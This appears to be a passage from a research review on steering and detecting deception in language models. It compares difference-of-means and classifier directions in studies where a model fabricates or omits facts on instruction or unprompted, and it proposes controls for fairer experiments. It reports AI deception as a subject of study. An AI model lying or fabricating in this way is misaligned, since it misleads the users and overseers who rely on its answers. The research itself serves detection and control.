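The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so suppression could barely lower the average. Luikham therefore took only the scenarios in which the model had fabricated and counted how many became honest. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of them honest, and subtracting the uninstructed direction made 86.2% honest, which correspond to 28 and 25 out of 29. Random directions made 35% honest on average.

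Without the random control, the flip rate would be misleading. The test includes only answers that started out as fabrications, so any disturbance that changes an answer can only lower the number of fabrications. About a third of the flips may have nothing to do with the direction being tested. The remaining effect is still large, at 51 to 62 percentage points.

The last token of the prompt was the best place to build a steering vector but a poor place to detect lies, with logistic regression reaching an AUROC of only 0.604 on uninstructed deception. The uninstructed direction's effect on omissions does not fit the earlier suspicion that it is mostly noise at that token. Averaging can explain how the direction has this effect even though detection is poor. A detector has to distinguish individual lies from honest examples, while an average over many examples can pick up a shift too small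 to classify any one of them.

Directions built from the response tokens were worse for steering, partly because they damaged the text. At strength 1.5, subtracting the response-token direction for uninstructed omissions raised the omission score from 49.7 to 75.4 and lowered the coherence score from 100 to 56. Garbled answers also leave out facts, so an omission score can rise without any deception.

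It is also unclear what the instructed directions represent, because at the last token of the prompt the model has just processed an order to answer honestly or deceptively. Adding the difference may work much like telling the model to deceive, and subtracting it like telling the model to be honest. That would be useful for control, but it would not show that the model's uninstructed lies normally depend on this direction.

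### A difference of means that steers the wrong way

A difference of means can also separate two classes perfectly and still fail to steer the model. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented things, such as the capital of a country called Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time when the subject did not exist. Differences in its activations separated invented subjects from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding the difference of means made the model refuse less and fabricate more.

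The direction that did produce refusals came from the model's output weights. Galeone and colleagues averaged the weight vectors for words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that begin an ordinary answer. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the difference-of-means vector.

The choice of examples may explain the failure. The two classes were defined by whether the question was about an invented or a real subject, not by how the model behaved. This model usually makes something up when asked about an unfamiliar name, so steering it toward "unfamiliar name" could well produce more fabrication. Comparing refusals with fabrications, using only questions about invented subjects, would better test whether averaging can find a steering direction.

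The result is consistent with Belrose's theorem. If the later layers trigger refusal based on the activation's component along something like the refusal direction, a negative cosine means that this component is slightly lower on average for invented subjects than for real ones. It therefore does not predict the labels, and the theorem does not apply.

The other behaviour Galeone and colleagues studied was whether the model wraps its JSON output in code fences. A single direction from the output weights both detected the fences and removed them from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. A difference of means for the same behaviour was nearly at right angles to that direction. Low similarity to a direction that works is therefore not a reliable sign that steering will fail, and Galeone and colleagues reject cosine similarity as a test of steerability.

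They also took a detection direction built from output weights and rotated it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real subjects. It is less clear whether the rotation mattered, because in the only comparison of angles, the unrotated direction led to refusals on 17 of 20 invented subjects and the rotated one on 18.

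Neither behaviour is lying. A model that makes up a capital for Norlandia may not believe otherwise, even if its activations encode that the name is unfamiliar. The experiment shows that a difference-of-means direction can fail to control what the model says, but it does not measure how often a direction computed from lies would fail.

### What a fair comparison needs

None of the three 2026 studies steers with both a difference of means and a classifier built from the same lies. Such an experiment would also need to steer with the classifier's weights multiplied by the covariance. If that vector steered about as well as the difference of means, the noise-cancelling part of the weights would probably explain why the classifier steers weakly.

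The vectors should have equal length, as in Al Zami and colleagues' test, but vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts. In Luikham's experiments, the unsteered model had a perplexity of 4.81, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text. Subtracting a random direction at strength 1 raised perplexity to at most 5.21. Subtracting fabrication directions of the same length raised it to between 7 and 8 when they came from the last prompt token, and to between 44 and 48 when they came from the response. Researchers should therefore test several strengths and compare methods both at equal length and at strengths that disturb the model equally.

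A difference of means computed after shuffling the honest and deceptive labels is a stronger control than a vector drawn uniformly at random, because it follows the few directions along which activations vary most. A uniformly random vector largely misses those directions. Contrasts between random roles, which Al Zami and colleagues built for their detection tests, would serve the same purpose as the shuffled labels.

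Removal tests whether the model depends on a direction, which adding a vector cannot establish. Subtracting a fixed vector is not removal, since it can push an activation past neutral and out the other side. EleutherAI extends the result on adding a concept to erasing one. When the label $z$ of each example is known, as 0 or 1, the erased activation is

$$x' = x-(z-\bar z)\,d ,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average label. Each class slides along the difference of means until the averages coincide. As in the utility comparison, this gives the difference of means an algebraic advantage, so researchers should train a new classifier after each removal and check how much it can still read. A small change in behaviour means little if the lies are still easy to detect.

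A grader should score an answer's manner separately from what it discloses. Steering with a contrast between two honest roles with very different styles, such as a warm one and a blunt one, would show how much style alone changes disclosure. A simpler check is to require one-word replies in the Luikham scenarios that ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a delivery vehicle finished its trip without help. The model would then have almost no room to sound like a spin doctor.
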